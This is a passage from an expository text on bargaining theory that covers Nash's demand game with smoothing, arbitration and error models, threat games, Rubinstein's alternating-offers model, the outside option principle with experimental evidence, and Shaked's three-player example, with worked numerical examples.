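Each player keeps raising her demand until raising it another 1% would reduce the probability of success by 1%. Someone with a large demand stops sooner, because she has more to lose. Rasmusen builds a different one-shot model on the same intuition. Players choose how tough to be, and toughness can cause a breakdown. The player with the bigger share has less reason to risk one, so they end up with equal shares.

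Together, the n conditions imply that h falls at rates proportional to 1/x₁, …, 1/xₙ as players 1, …, n raise their demands. The Nash product rises at rates in the same proportions, so at an equilibrium the surface of equal probability of success is tangent to the surface of equal Nash product. If the surfaces of equal probability follow the Pareto frontier more and more closely as the uncertainty vanishes, then in the limit the frontier itself is tangent to a surface of equal Nash product, which happens only at the Nash solution.

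Suppose A, B and C don't know exactly how much of the good there is. If their demands add up to 1 + z, there is enough with probability 1 − (z/ε)², and never enough once z reaches ε. The conditions for the three players are

1/x_A = 1/x_B = 1/(2x_C) = 2z/(ε² − z²),

where x now stands for a share of the good. The demands are therefore in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 however large ε is. If ε is 0.1, A and B demand about 0.405 each and C about 0.202, and they succeed 98.5% of the time. If ε is 0.01, the demands are within 0.0001 of the Nash solution.

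### What the uncertainty must look like

The example works because the probability of success falls slowly at first. Suppose instead that the size of the good is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 1.1. If the demands add up to exactly one unit, asking for another hundredth of a unit brings a 10% risk of getting nothing. A, who has a share of 0.4, would gain only 2.5%, so she doesn't ask for it. Every division that gives A and B at least 0.1 each and C at least 0.05 is still an equilibrium. Narrowing the range only adds equilibria, because the first step beyond the frontier becomes riskier.

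The shape of the surfaces of equal probability also matters. Even when they lie very close to the frontier, they can wobble, so their slope differs from the frontier's at many points. Each wobble could support an equilibrium far from the Nash solution.

For any number of players and a smooth frontier, three conditions are enough to make every equilibrium with a reasonable chance of agreement converge to the Nash solution:

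- At any fixed distance outside the feasible set, the probability of success shrinks to zero as the uncertainty vanishes.
- The probability starts to fall gradually at the frontier.
- Near the frontier, the slopes of the surfaces of equal probability approach the slope of the frontier.

The example with ε has equilibria in which talks are bound to fail, because demands are so high that no single player can make agreement possible by asking for less. These equilibria disappear if the probability of success never reaches zero but falls at an increasing proportional rate as z grows, for instance as exp(−(z/ε)²). A player who faces excessive demands then does better to ask for very little, because the lower total makes success much more likely.

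*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) notes that Nash described the limit but gave no explicit smoothing function. It cites a 1991 theorem by Eric van Damme showing that, for two players, the Nash solution is the only equilibrium that survives every slight smoothing in a certain class. Abreu and Pearce worked out another formal version in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015). They require the probability to be continuously differentiable everywhere, so it must start falling gradually. They also require it to fall very rapidly far from the frontier, and they impose the condition on slopes.

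### Who makes up the difference?

Demands that exceed the feasible set can succeed only if the players were wrong about what was feasible or an outsider makes up the shortfall. Osborne and Rubinstein avoided both assumptions in 1990 by letting compatible demands close to the frontier occasionally fail, but each failure wastes gains that the players have already agreed on.

Anbarci, Rong and Roy use an arbiter instead in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. If two players make incompatible demands, the talks usually break down, but with some probability an arbiter steps in and grants one of the two demands in full. The other player gets the most that is still feasible. The further apart the demands are, the less likely the arbiter is to step in. If he is equally likely to side with either player, the outcomes converge to the Nash solution as he steps in less often.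 If he sides with the first player with probability q, they converge to the weighted Nash solution with weights q and 1 − q.

In one example from Anbarci and colleagues, two people divide a fixed total, and a whole number n controls how rapidly the chance of arbitration falls as the demands move apart. When n is 5, each person demands about 55% of the total. Together the demands exceed the total, but the arbiter steps in about 95% of the time. When n is 50, each demands about 50.5%. Anbarci and colleagues also give a plausible-looking rule for the arbiter under which every efficient division remains an equilibrium. With that rule, the chance of arbitration drops abruptly as soon as the demands become incompatible, as in the example where the good's size is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 1.1.

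All these models also require the players to commit before they learn how much is available. Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme (2004), in *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise*, let each of two players either make a demand in advance or wait until the size of the surplus is known, and found two strict equilibria. The outcome can be lopsided because, if one player commits to nearly everything and the uncertainty is small, the other does best to wait and take what is left. If the other waits, the first has no reason to ask for less.

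### Errors in the demands

Uncertainty can also come from people's mistakes. In Hans Carlsson's 1991 model, both players know exactly what is feasible, but a random error changes each demand after the player has chosen it. If the demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed, a fixed rule divides it. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, report that as the errors vanish, the only efficient equilibrium approaches a weighted Nash solution, and the rule for the leftover surplus determines the weights.

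A player who receives a larger fraction of the leftover ends up with less overall. Suppose the players' utilities equal their shares and player i receives a fraction λᵢ of whatever is left over. If she raises her demand by a cent and the demands stay compatible, she gains only 1 − λᵢ of a cent, because the leftover shrinks by a cent and she loses her fraction of it. If the extra cent makes the demands incompatible, she loses her whole share. That risk is the same for every player, because it depends only on the total demanded, so in equilibrium the players' shares are proportional to 1 − λᵢ.

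If the first of two players gets three quarters of the leftover, she ends up with a quarter of the total. She has little reason to ask for more, since most of what she leaves unclaimed comes back to her. The same calculation applies to larger groups. With three players, if A gets half of the leftover and B and C get a quarter each, the shares approach 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Dividing the leftover equally, or throwing it away, gives each player a third. The weights here have nothing to do with skill or patience. The rule for handling the leftover decides the outcome even as mistakes disappear, although it seems to matter only when someone makes one.

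Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, found that Carlsson's payoff formulas are wrong. Carlsson limits the size of errors, and the correct formula depends on how the gap between the two demands compares with those limits, but he used one formula throughout. Since most of his analysis relies on it, Van Essen thinks none of the claims in Carlsson's paper can be taken as proved.

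Van Essen then proves convergence in a simpler model with a buyer and a seller. Suppose an object is worth $100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. Each gives a price to an intermediary, who reports it with an error that is equally likely to be anything up to $5 in either direction. They trade if the reported bid is at least the reported asking price. The buyer pays his reported bid and the seller receives her reported asking price, so neither gets the difference. In the only equilibrium with any trade, the buyer bids about $54, the seller asks for about $46, and they trade 98% of the time. With errors of up to $1, the bid is $50.96 and the asking price is $49.04. As the errors vanish, both prices approach $50, the Nash solution.

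Each error is equally likely to take any value in its range, but the probability of trade falls gradually at first because trade fails only when two independent errors are both close to their extremes. There are still equilibria without trade, such as one in which the seller asks for $105 and the buyer bids −$5. Van Essen's proof also doesn't cover rules that share the leftover between the traders, which are the rules that lead to unequal weights.

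### Guessing what the others will demand

In equilibrium, players correctly predict each other's demands. Glycopantis and Muir (1997), in *On the N-Player Bargaining Problem*, consider players who can't do this and treat every possible demand by the others as equally likely.

With two players, this leads to the product rule. If the first player demands x₁, the second can get at most some amount y. If the second player's demand is equally likely to be anything between 0 and his best outcome b, the two demands are compatible with probability y/b. The first player therefore maximises x₁ × y/b, which is the Nash product of the agreement (x₁, y) divided by a constant. The second player does the same calculation, so each demands what the Nash solution gives them, and the demands are compatible.

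With more players, the probability that the others' demands fit is no longer proportional to a single player's utility. The method still works for dividing one good when everyone's utility equals her share. With n players, a demand of x succeeds with probability proportional to (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, so the player's expected utility is proportional to x × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is largest when x = 1/n. The method also gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to A, B and C.

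It can fail, however, even in a problem that treats all players alike. Suppose three players can have any utilities between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2, as in Roth's impossibility proof. The Nash solution gives each of them 2/3. If one player demands x, the others' demands are compatible with hers with probability 1 − x²/2, so she maximises x × (1 − x²/2) and demands about 0.82. When all three do this, they get nothing because their demands add up to about 2.45, which is more than 2.

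For such cases, Glycopantis and Muir have each player consider one opponent at a time. She treats the remaining players' amounts as fixed, works out what she would demand from that opponent, and repeats this for each opponent. As in Harsanyi's theorem about pairs, only the Nash solution satisfies all of these two-person calculations at once. In the last example, if the third player has 2/3, the other two can share 4/3, and each demands 2/3.

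The players' beliefs are wrong, since nobody chooses at random. The result also depends on what they consider equally likely. Suppose A and C divide one unit, and each treats all shares the other might ask for, rather than all utilities, as equally likely. A then demands 1/2 and C demands 1/3, which leaves 1/6 of the good unclaimed. The Nash solution would give A 2/3 and C 1/3. People who bargain over money would naturally think in shares, so ignorance alone doesn't lead to the product rule.

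### Choosing a threat

So far the disagreement point has been fixed. But a union can decide whether to strike if the talks fail, and a country can decide which tariffs to impose. Nash's 1953 paper therefore adds an earlier stage, in which each of two players commits to a threat, an action she will take if they don't agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players then make their demands. (A threat differs from an outside option, which a player can leave the talks to take but doesn't have to.)

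Suppose Rose chooses the top or bottom row of a game and Colin chooses the left or right column. The top row pays (5, 5) on the left and (0, 3) on the right, and the bottom row pays (1, −3) and (−1, −3), with Rose's payoff first. The players can also pay each other, and their utility is proportional to money. The best they can do together is to choose top and left, for a total of 10. The Nash solution gives each of them the disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining gain, so if the threats lead to (d₁, d₂), Rose ends up with

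(10 + d₁ − d₂)/2

and Colin gets the rest. Rose wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and Colin wants it to be as small as possible. The table shows the disagreement point for each pair of threats and the final payoffs that follow from it.

| | Colin threatens left | Colin threatens right |
|---|---|---|
| Rose threatens top | (5, 5), so they get (5, 5) | (0, 3), so they get (3.5, 6.5) |
| Rose threatens bottom | (1, −3), so they get (7, 3) | (−1, −3), so they get (6, 4) |

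Rose does better by threatening bottom, whatever Colin does. Colin's best reply is to threaten right, which lowers Rose's payoff by 2 if the talks fail and does not lower his own. If both carried out their threats, the payoffs would be (−1, −3). The final payoffs are (6, 4), which they reach by choosing top and left and having Colin pay Rose 1.

Without threats, Rose and Colin would have had nothing to bargain about. Top gives Rose a higher payoff whatever Colin does, and Colin's best reply is left, so they would reach (5, 5) by themselves. Rose gets her extra unit by committing to an action she would regret. If the talks failed and Colin carried out his threat, she would get 0 by switching to top and −1 by carrying out hers. But compared with top, her threat lowers Colin's payoff by 6 and her own by only 1.

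### Two players and three

With two players, the threats always lead to a single pair of final payoffs, even when the players can't transfer utility. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain that the final agreement is always on the Pareto frontier, so any change of threats that helps one player hurts the other.

Suppose there are two equilibrium pairs of threats, and Rose uses her threat from the second pair while Colin uses his from the first. Compared with the first pair, only Rose has changed her threat, and she can't gain because her original threat was a best reply. Compared with the second pair, only Colin has changed his, so he can't gain and Rose therefore can't lose. Rose must then get at least as much from the first pair as from the second. The same argument with the pairs exchanged shows the reverse,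 so both pairs give her the same payoff. Harsanyi made a related point at the Nobel seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues. He said that the best threats have the same maximin and minimax properties as the best strategies in a two-person zero-sum game, which means each player can secure her payoff whatever the other threatens.

With three players, changing a threat can hurt one player and help the other two, so those two have a common interest in choosing the same target. Suppose three countries can share a gain of 12 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. Before the talks, each commits to impose sanctions on one of the other two if the talks fail. A country loses 6 from sanctions, but only if both of the others impose them.

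If A and B both threaten C, the disagreement point is (0, 0, −6). The Nash solution divides the gain of 18 over disagreement equally, so A and B get 6 each and C gets 0. C can't improve on this by changing its own threat. A can't gain by dropping its threat against C, because its payoff would then be 4 or 6, and the same is true of B. Joint threats against A or against B are equilibria for the same reason, so each country may end up with 6 or with nothing. If each country threatened a different one, all three would get 4, but this is not an equilibrium, because any of them could get 6 by switching targets to join another's threat.

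The product rule still gives a unique agreement once the disagreement point is fixed, but self-interest no longer determines that point. The countries in this example commit separately. Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024) covers cases where smaller groups can make their own agreements, and treats what each group could obtain as a constraint on the final agreement, not as a new disagreement point.

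### Threats that last one period

Rose's threat raises a difficulty for Nash's model even with two players. If their demands are incompatible, both players must carry out their threats permanently, although both would rather resume bargaining. Abreu and Pearce (2015) remove this difficulty by letting the players resume bargaining.

In Abreu and Pearce's dynamic model, two people play the same game in every period. They can sign an enforceable contract that settles how they will play from then on. Until they do, their threats determine what they earn, but if their demands are incompatible, they can choose new threats and demands after just one period. Abreu and Pearce add smoothing of the kind described above, so slightly excessive demands may still succeed. As the smoothing vanishes, payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game in every stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which behaviour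 doesn't depend on earlier offers. According to Anbarci and colleagues, this result doesn't depend on the players' time preferences.

The example of Rose and Colin shows why a threat that lasts one period can have the same effect as a permanent one. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9 and expect to agree on (6, 4) next period if they fail now. We average their payoffs over time, with a weight of 0.1 on the current period. If they fail to agree now and carry out their threats, Rose gets 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 6 = 5.3 and Colin gets 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.3. Agreeing now gives them 10 in total, which is 1.4 more than they would get together by failing. Splitting that gain equally gives them (6, 4) again.

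Each player now loses 0.7 if they fail to agree, instead of the 7 they would lose under permanent threats. Both losses have shrunk in the same proportion, so the division doesn't change. Rose still does best to threaten bottom, because the same calculation would give her 5.75 if she threatened top for one period. The players still have to keep their word for a single period, but this is a much weaker assumption than Nash's. The 2015 paper also extends the analysis to stochastic games, in which the game can change from one period to the next.

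Models with stubborn players can also reach this result without smoothing. Abreu and Pearce's 2007 paper assumes a small chance that each player is stubborn, meaning that they follow a fixed strategy such as always making the same demand. An ordinary player can then pretend to be stubborn, and each side waits for the other to give in. The paper builds on earlier models by Kambe and by Abreu and Gul, which led to the Nash solution in bargaining without threats.

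In the example of Zeuthen's theory, A's proposal gives her a utility of 75 and B a utility of 5, while B's proposal gives her 51 and him 7. Suppose each insists on their own proposal, and both discount delayed utility at an interest rate r. By holding out, B loses 5r of utility per unit of time, but he gains 7 − 5 = 2 if A gives in. He is therefore just willing to wait if A gives in at a rate of 5r/2, or 2.5r. A loses 51r per unit of time by holding out and gains 75 − 51 = 24 if B gives in, so she is just willing to wait if B gives in at a rate of 51r/24, or about 2.1r.

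The higher the rate at which an ordinary player would give in, the faster holding out convinces the other side that she is stubborn. A's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster than B's. If stubborn people are very rare to begin with, B's reputation would lag so far behind that he almost certainly gives in at the start. Comparing the two rates amounts to comparing the products of utilities at the two proposals, as under Zeuthen's rule. Zeuthen had to assume that B would concede, but here conceding is in B's interest.

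When the players can also hurt each other while they wait, any player can secure almost her payoff from Nash's threat game by always demanding that payoff and carrying out her Nash threat until the other side gives in. This requires enforceable contracts. Without them, nobody can guarantee the other side a share of future gains, and a great many divisions are possible again.

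## Why do alternating offers between two players approach the Nash solution?

Nash's demand game gives each player one demand and no chance to revise it. In practice, someone who announces a final offer can usually make another, so the other side has little reason to believe it is final. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game removes this commitment to a single demand. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a good. The game ends when one accepts the other's proposal, and a player who rejects a proposal makes the next one a round later. A rejected offer binds nobody, there is no last round, and players who never agree get nothing. The players' only reason to settle is that waiting makes them worse off.

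Nash equilibrium alone allows any division, because it permits empty threats. Suppose A insists on 0.9 of the good and B offers her 0.85. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, getting 0.9 of the good a round later is worth only 0.81 to her now. She does better to accept, so subgame perfection rules out her refusal.

### With and without a last round

Games with a fixed number of rounds, which Ingolf Ståhl studied before Rubinstein, show how delay affects the split. Suppose each player's utility equals their share and δ is 0.9. With one round, the proposer keeps everything, because the other player gains nothing by refusing. With two rounds, the second proposer could get everything by waiting, which is worth 0.9 to him now, so the first proposer must offer him 0.9 and keeps 0.1. With three rounds, he would get only 0.1 by waiting for his turn, so she offers him 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

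It helps to be the player who would make the last proposal, but this advantage shrinks with every extra round. The first proposer gets about 0.524 with fifty rounds and 0.529 with fifty-one.

Rubinstein's game has no last round to reason back from, but A faces the same situation every time she proposes, and so does B. Suppose A always proposes agreement a, and B always proposes agreement b. Each accepts an offer that is worth at least as much as waiting one round and having their own proposal accepted. Neither proposer will offer more than that, so

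u_A(b) = δ × u_A(a) and u_B(a) = δ × u_B(b).

If each player's utility equals their share, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which is about 0.526 at δ = 0.9. Neither player can gain by departing from these strategies. If A asks for more than a gives her, B refuses and she gets b a round later. That is worth δ² times as much to her as getting a now. If A rejects b, she gets a one round later, which is worth the same to her as accepting b.

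### Why there is no other equilibrium

These strategies ignore past play. Players could also react to it, for instance by punishing anyone who had asked for too much, and in many games such punishments support a wide range of outcomes. Rubinstein proved that they add no new outcomes in this game. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a shorter proof, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) presents it in a general form.

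Each player's utility still equals their share, and both players still have the same discount factor. Let M be the most that the first proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least.

- A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later. He can't get more than M then, which is worth δM now, so he accepts any offer above δM. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − δM, or as close to it as she likes, so m ≥ 1 − δM.
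- By rejecting, he can also make sure of at least δm. That leaves at most 1 − δm for the proposer, so M ≤ 1 − δm.

Subtracting one inequality from the other gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal. The proposer then gets 1/(1 + δ) in every equilibrium, and the other player gets at least δ/(1 + δ). These shares add up to the whole good, and delay would shrink the total, so the first offer is accepted.

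The proof also works for other utilities and unequal discount factors, as long as the two indifference equations have only one solution. Concave utility functions guarantee this. The proof does not extend to three players, who can sustain almost any division in equilibrium.

Even with two players, the equilibrium is unique only if the good is finely divisible. Suppose they are splitting a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99. Waiting a round then costs less than a cent, so a player who expects 40 cents would rather reject 39 and wait. Both players can hold out this way for any division, so every division is again an equilibrium. If δ approaches 1 while the smallest coin stays the same, the equilibrium therefore stops being unique before δ reaches the limit. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think this is usually not a problem, because people distinguish amounts of money more finely than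 they distinguish costs of delay.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be several equilibria when the players' actions in a separate game determine what each earns in every round without agreement.

### Two offers with the same product

The product appears when we put the two indifference equations together. Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's utility by δ and divides B's utility by δ, so the product of their utilities doesn't change:

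u_A(a) × u_B(a) = u_A(a) × δ × u_B(b) = u_A(b) × u_B(b).

Along the Pareto frontier, the Nash product rises to a single peak at the Nash solution and then falls. The two players' proposals have the same product, so if they differ, they must lie on opposite sides of that peak, with the Nash solution between them. As δ approaches 1, each player's utilities from the two proposals become almost equal, so both proposals converge to the Nash solution.

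Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed this convergence for two versions of the game, one in which the players settle because they are impatient and one in which they settle because the talks might break down. The same calculation works for any number of players if their strategies ignore the history of the talks.

Rubinstein's equilibrium is closely connected to Zeuthen's theory, in which the player less willing to risk a breakdown concedes. In that theory, A's limit is 1 − u_A(b)/u_A(a), the largest risk of breakdown she would run to get her own proposal a instead of B's proposal b. In Rubinstein's equilibrium both players' limits equal 1 − δ, so under Zeuthen's rule neither would have to concede before the other.

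The result also partly answers Serrano's worry that a game can be designed to produce any rule. Rubinstein's rules mention only shares and dates, so a referee could enforce them without knowing anyone's utility. Hervé Moulin's 1984 game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't require that knowledge either, but it begins with an auction, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this counts as bargaining in the usual sense. The players bid probabilities for the right to make the first proposal. If the other player rejects the winner's proposal, he makes a counter-proposal. If she accepts it, a referee holds a lottery that carries out the counter-proposal with the probability she bid and otherwise leaves both players with the disagreement outcome.

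### An example with unequal utilities

Suppose A's utility equals her share x, and B's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x), as in the example of Zeuthen's concessions. Let x be the share A proposes for herself and y the share B proposes for her. The indifference conditions are

y = δx and √(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y).

Squaring the second condition and replacing y with δx gives 1 − x = δ²(1 − δx), so

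x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

At δ = 0.9, A proposes to keep 0.701 and leave B with 0.299, which gives B a utility of 0.547. If B refused, he could keep 0.369 a round later. That would give him a utility of 0.607, or 0.547 after discounting, so he gains nothing by refusing.

| δ | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first | Product of utilities at either proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
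| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.3240 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.3833 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.3849 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.3849 |

In the limit, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, as under the product rule. When delay greatly reduces the value of an agreement, the first proposer has a large advantage. At δ = 0.5, A's share is twice as large when she proposes first as when B does. This advantage does not come from either player's preferences, and it disappears when offers follow each other quickly.

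Someone who has just rejected an offer would like to reply at once, so a rule that makes him wait a whole round seems artificial. Making the rounds very short also answers this objection, because he then hardly has to wait.

### Unequal patience

So far both players have had the same discount factor. Suppose instead that A's utility from an agreement shrinks at a rate of 5% a year and B's at 10% a year. If both have utilities equal to their shares, A gets

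(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A × δ_B)

when she proposes first. With one offer a month, this is about 0.668. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, A's share approaches r_B/(r_A + r_B), where r_A and r_B are the discount rates, which here is 2/3. B's impatience costs him a sixth of the good even though neither player loses anything noticeable by waiting for the next offer. Both players' costs of waiting vanish, but B's stays twice as large as A's.

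The general result is a weighted Nash solution, for a reason that takes only a small change to the earlier calculation. If a round lasts for a time τ, a player with discount rate r has a discount factor of e^(−rτ). Raising her utility to the power 1/r turns this factor into e^(−τ), which is the same for both players. Moving from A's proposal to B's therefore multiplies A's adjusted utility and divides B's by the same number, so both proposals have the same value of

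u_A^(1/r_A) × u_B^(1/r_B).

As the rounds get shorter, the proposals approach the agreement that maximises this weighted product. A player's bargaining power in this model is one divided by her discount rate. In Kalai's replication result, the weights come from the number of people on each side who must consent, but here a single person can have a large weight because she is patient.

The weights depend partly on how we write the utilities. In the table, B's utility from getting a share s after t rounds is √s × 0.9ᵗ. Squaring it gives s × 0.81ᵗ, which ranks every combination of share and delay in the same order. We could therefore describe B as having utility equal to his share and being about twice as impatient as A. The formula for unequal discount factors then gives A (1 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81) = 0.701, as before. We can call the limit an ordinary Nash solution for one pair of utility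 functions or a weighted solution for another, and we can't tell from the players' choices over shares and dates which description is right.

These utilities needn't be the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of Nash's theory, because nobody in the impatience model chooses between lotteries. The square root describes how B trades money against time, which may be unrelated to his fear of losing the deal. An economist who put the players' measured attitudes to risk into Nash's formula could therefore predict the wrong division.

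The result also depends on delay reducing payoffs by a percentage. Rubinstein considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round, such as a lawyer's fee. If A's fee is even slightly lower than B's, A gets the whole good when she proposes first, and all but one round of her own fee when B does. If the fees are equal and less than the value of the good, there are many equilibria, and when each fee is no more than a third of the good's value, some involve costly delay. No product of utilities is constant between the two proposals, because each round of delay subtracts a fixed amount from a player's utility instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor.

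### A risk that talks break down

In the other version of the game, the players don't mind waiting. But after each rejection there is a probability p that some outside event ends the talks for good, for instance because a rival buyer takes the house they were negotiating over. The players then receive their breakdown payoffs, d_A and d_B. Accepting b must now be as good for A as a gamble between breakdown and having her own proposal accepted:

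u_A(b) = (1 − p) × u_A(a) + p × d_A.

Subtracting d_A from both sides shows that her gain over breakdown from b is 1 − p times her gain from a. The same is true for B with the proposals exchanged. The gains therefore satisfy the same equations as the utilities did before, with 1 − p in place of δ, so both proposals have the same product of gains. As p approaches zero, the proposals converge to the Nash solution with the breakdown payoffs as the disagreement point.

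This version is closer to Nash's own theory. The players choose between gambles, so their utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and a cautious player gets less because each rejection is risky. Both players face the same p, so their weights are equal.

Suppose A and B divide one unit with utilities equal to their shares, and B would get 0.3 after a breakdown while A would get nothing. If A proposes first, B gets 0.632 when p is 0.1 and 0.648 when p is 0.01. As p approaches 0, B's share approaches 0.65, which is his breakdown payoff plus half of the remaining 0.7.

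Many negotiations involve both impatience and risk. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a general principle for the disagreement point in such cases: ask what each player would receive if both sides refused every offer. Suppose talks break down at a rate λ per year, and player i has discount rate rᵢ. Refusing everything means waiting for the breakdown, which is worth

λ × dᵢ/(λ + rᵢ),

and the player's weight is 1/(λ + rᵢ). If λ is 5% a year, A's discount rate is 5% and B's is 10%, then B's breakdown payoff of 0.3 is worth only 0.1 at the start of the talks. The weights are in the ratio 3 : 2, so A gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and B gets 0.46. When the risk of breakdown is small compared with the discount rates, the disagreement point approaches perpetual delay and patience determines the weights. When it is large by comparison, the disagreement point approaches the breakdown payoffs and the weights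 become equal.

The same principle applies when players receive income during the talks. If a union and a firm bargain during a strike, the disagreement point should be the income each side receives while the strike lasts.

### An alternative that a player can leave for

A worker chooses whether to leave for another job, whereas a random breakdown happens whatever anyone wants. This difference changes the outcome, so not every alternative belongs in the disagreement point. Economists who model wage bargaining have often included a worker's next-best job in it.

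Suppose A and B are equally patient, divide one unit with utilities equal to their shares, and make offers in quick succession. Whenever B rejects an offer, he may leave for an outside option worth 0.3, in which case A gets nothing. But B can expect about 0.5 if he stays, so A knows he would not carry out a threat to leave, and each player still gets about 0.5.

Suppose the option is worth 0.6. B would leave after any offer below 0.6, so A offers 0.6 and keeps 0.4. She doesn't have to offer more, because B can't do better elsewhere or by continuing to bargain. The table compares these outcomes with what B would get if an unlikely random event, instead of his own decision, ended the talks and gave him the same alternative.

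| Value of B's alternative | B's payoff if only a random event ends the talks | B's payoff if he chooses whether to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, attributes the difference to what happens after an offer is rejected. If talks can break down at random, a better alternative reduces what B stands to lose each time he rejects an offer, so he can always hold out for more. If B himself decides whether to leave, an alternative he would not take has no effect on what he can expect after rejecting an offer.

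This is the outside option principle. An outside option sets a floor on a player's payoff but doesn't shift the disagreement point. To apply the product rule, we remove every agreement that gives someone less than their outside option and still measure gains relative to the payoffs from perpetual delay. If the original Nash solution is still available, it remains the solution, as Nash's independence axiom requires. If it isn't, the player whose option is better than her original payoff gets exactly the value of that option. When the options together are worth more than the whole good, the players don't reach an agreement.

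In *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, Talamàs (2019) gives the example of a graduate and an employer who can produce a dollar together. The graduate could work elsewhere for a wage w, and the employer could hire someone equally good for a higher wage w′. The principle predicts a wage of 50 cents, unless the graduate could earn more than that elsewhere or the employer could pay someone else less. With w at 30 cents and w′ at 80 cents, neither alternative affects the wage. If we treated the alternatives as disagreement payoffs, the graduate would start from 30 cents and the employer from 20. They would split the remaining 50 cents equally, so the wage would be 55 cents, and a change in either alternative would change it.

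The principle depends on when players can leave. In these examples, B can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, so A always has a last chance to keep him. Shaked showed in 1987 that there can be several equilibria if a player can leave right after the other side rejects her offer. She can then present an offer as final, and the other player believes her in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein associate this timing with fast markets where traders make binding deals by telephone, and their own timing with face-to-face bargaining. They also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in another model, although the two models aren't strictly comparable.

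### Evidence on outside options

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment*. They compared two predictions about how people would bargain when an outside option was available. The first followed the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. The second came from working out optimal play in a bargaining game, and implied that an outside option would not affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. The second prediction performed well by comparison.

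A successful prediction is less informative when the players are equally patient and the option is modest, as in the second row of the table. The strategic prediction is then an even split, and people often divide money equally for other reasons, as they did in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment. Cases like the third row are more informative because the principle predicts a specific unequal division.

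Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, ran a broader experiment that varied combinations of the discount factor, the outside options, the probability that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargaining often wasted part of the possible gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the theory was better at predicting how a change in circumstances would shift the bargaining than at predicting the outcome itself.

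Wages provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If unemployment benefits were part of a worker's disagreement payoff, raising them should raise wages even for people who don't intend to quit. Talamàs cites a 2018 study by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues that found wages hardly responded to sharp increases in benefits. He takes this to suggest that unemployment is not a credible outside option in wage bargaining. Under the outside option principle, a somewhat higher benefit doesn't improve most workers' bargaining position because they would still do worse by leaving for unemployment than by continuing to bargain.

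## Why does the same game with three players allow almost any outcome?

Rubinstein's game extends naturally to three players. A proposes a division of one unit, B answers, and if B accepts, C answers too. The division takes effect only if both accept. Otherwise B proposes in the next round, then C, then A again. Each player's utility equals their share, they all have the same discount factor δ, and they get nothing if they never agree.

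Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows only one division with two players, but with three players and δ of at least 1/2, it allows any division in the first round, including one in which the first proposer gets nothing. Avner Shaked came up with the example that proves this. He never published it, and the survey *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Sutton 1986) made it known. Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis contains a similar proof.

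### How to sustain an arbitrary division

Suppose δ is 0.9 and everyone expects A to get 0.1 of the unit, B 0.2 and C 0.7. If A, who proposes first, asks for more than 0.1, she leaves less than the whole unit for B and C, so at least one of them is offered less than half. In equilibrium, that player rejects the offer and gets the whole unit by agreement in the next round, which is worth 0.9 now, so A gets nothing.

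For example, A might keep 0.2 and offer B and C 0.4 each. B's share is twice what B expected, but B still does better by rejecting the offer.

Binmore and colleagues describe the complete strategies in terms of four "states (of mind)". In each state, the players expect either the original division or one of the three that give a single player everything. Each proposer offers the division that the players currently expect. A responder accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting a round for their expected share. The expected division changes only when a proposer asks for more than their expected share. The players then expect the whole unit to go to a responder who was offered less than half. If both responders were offered less than half, it goes to whoever answers first.

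The table compares what each player gets by following these strategies with what they get by departing from them once. All payoffs are discounted to the round in which the player decides.

| Decision | Payoff from following the strategy | Payoff from departing |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes the expected division | 0.1 | 0 if she asks for more |
| B answers the expected offer | 0.2 by accepting | 0.18 by rejecting |
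| C answers the expected offer | 0.7 by accepting | 0.63 by rejecting |
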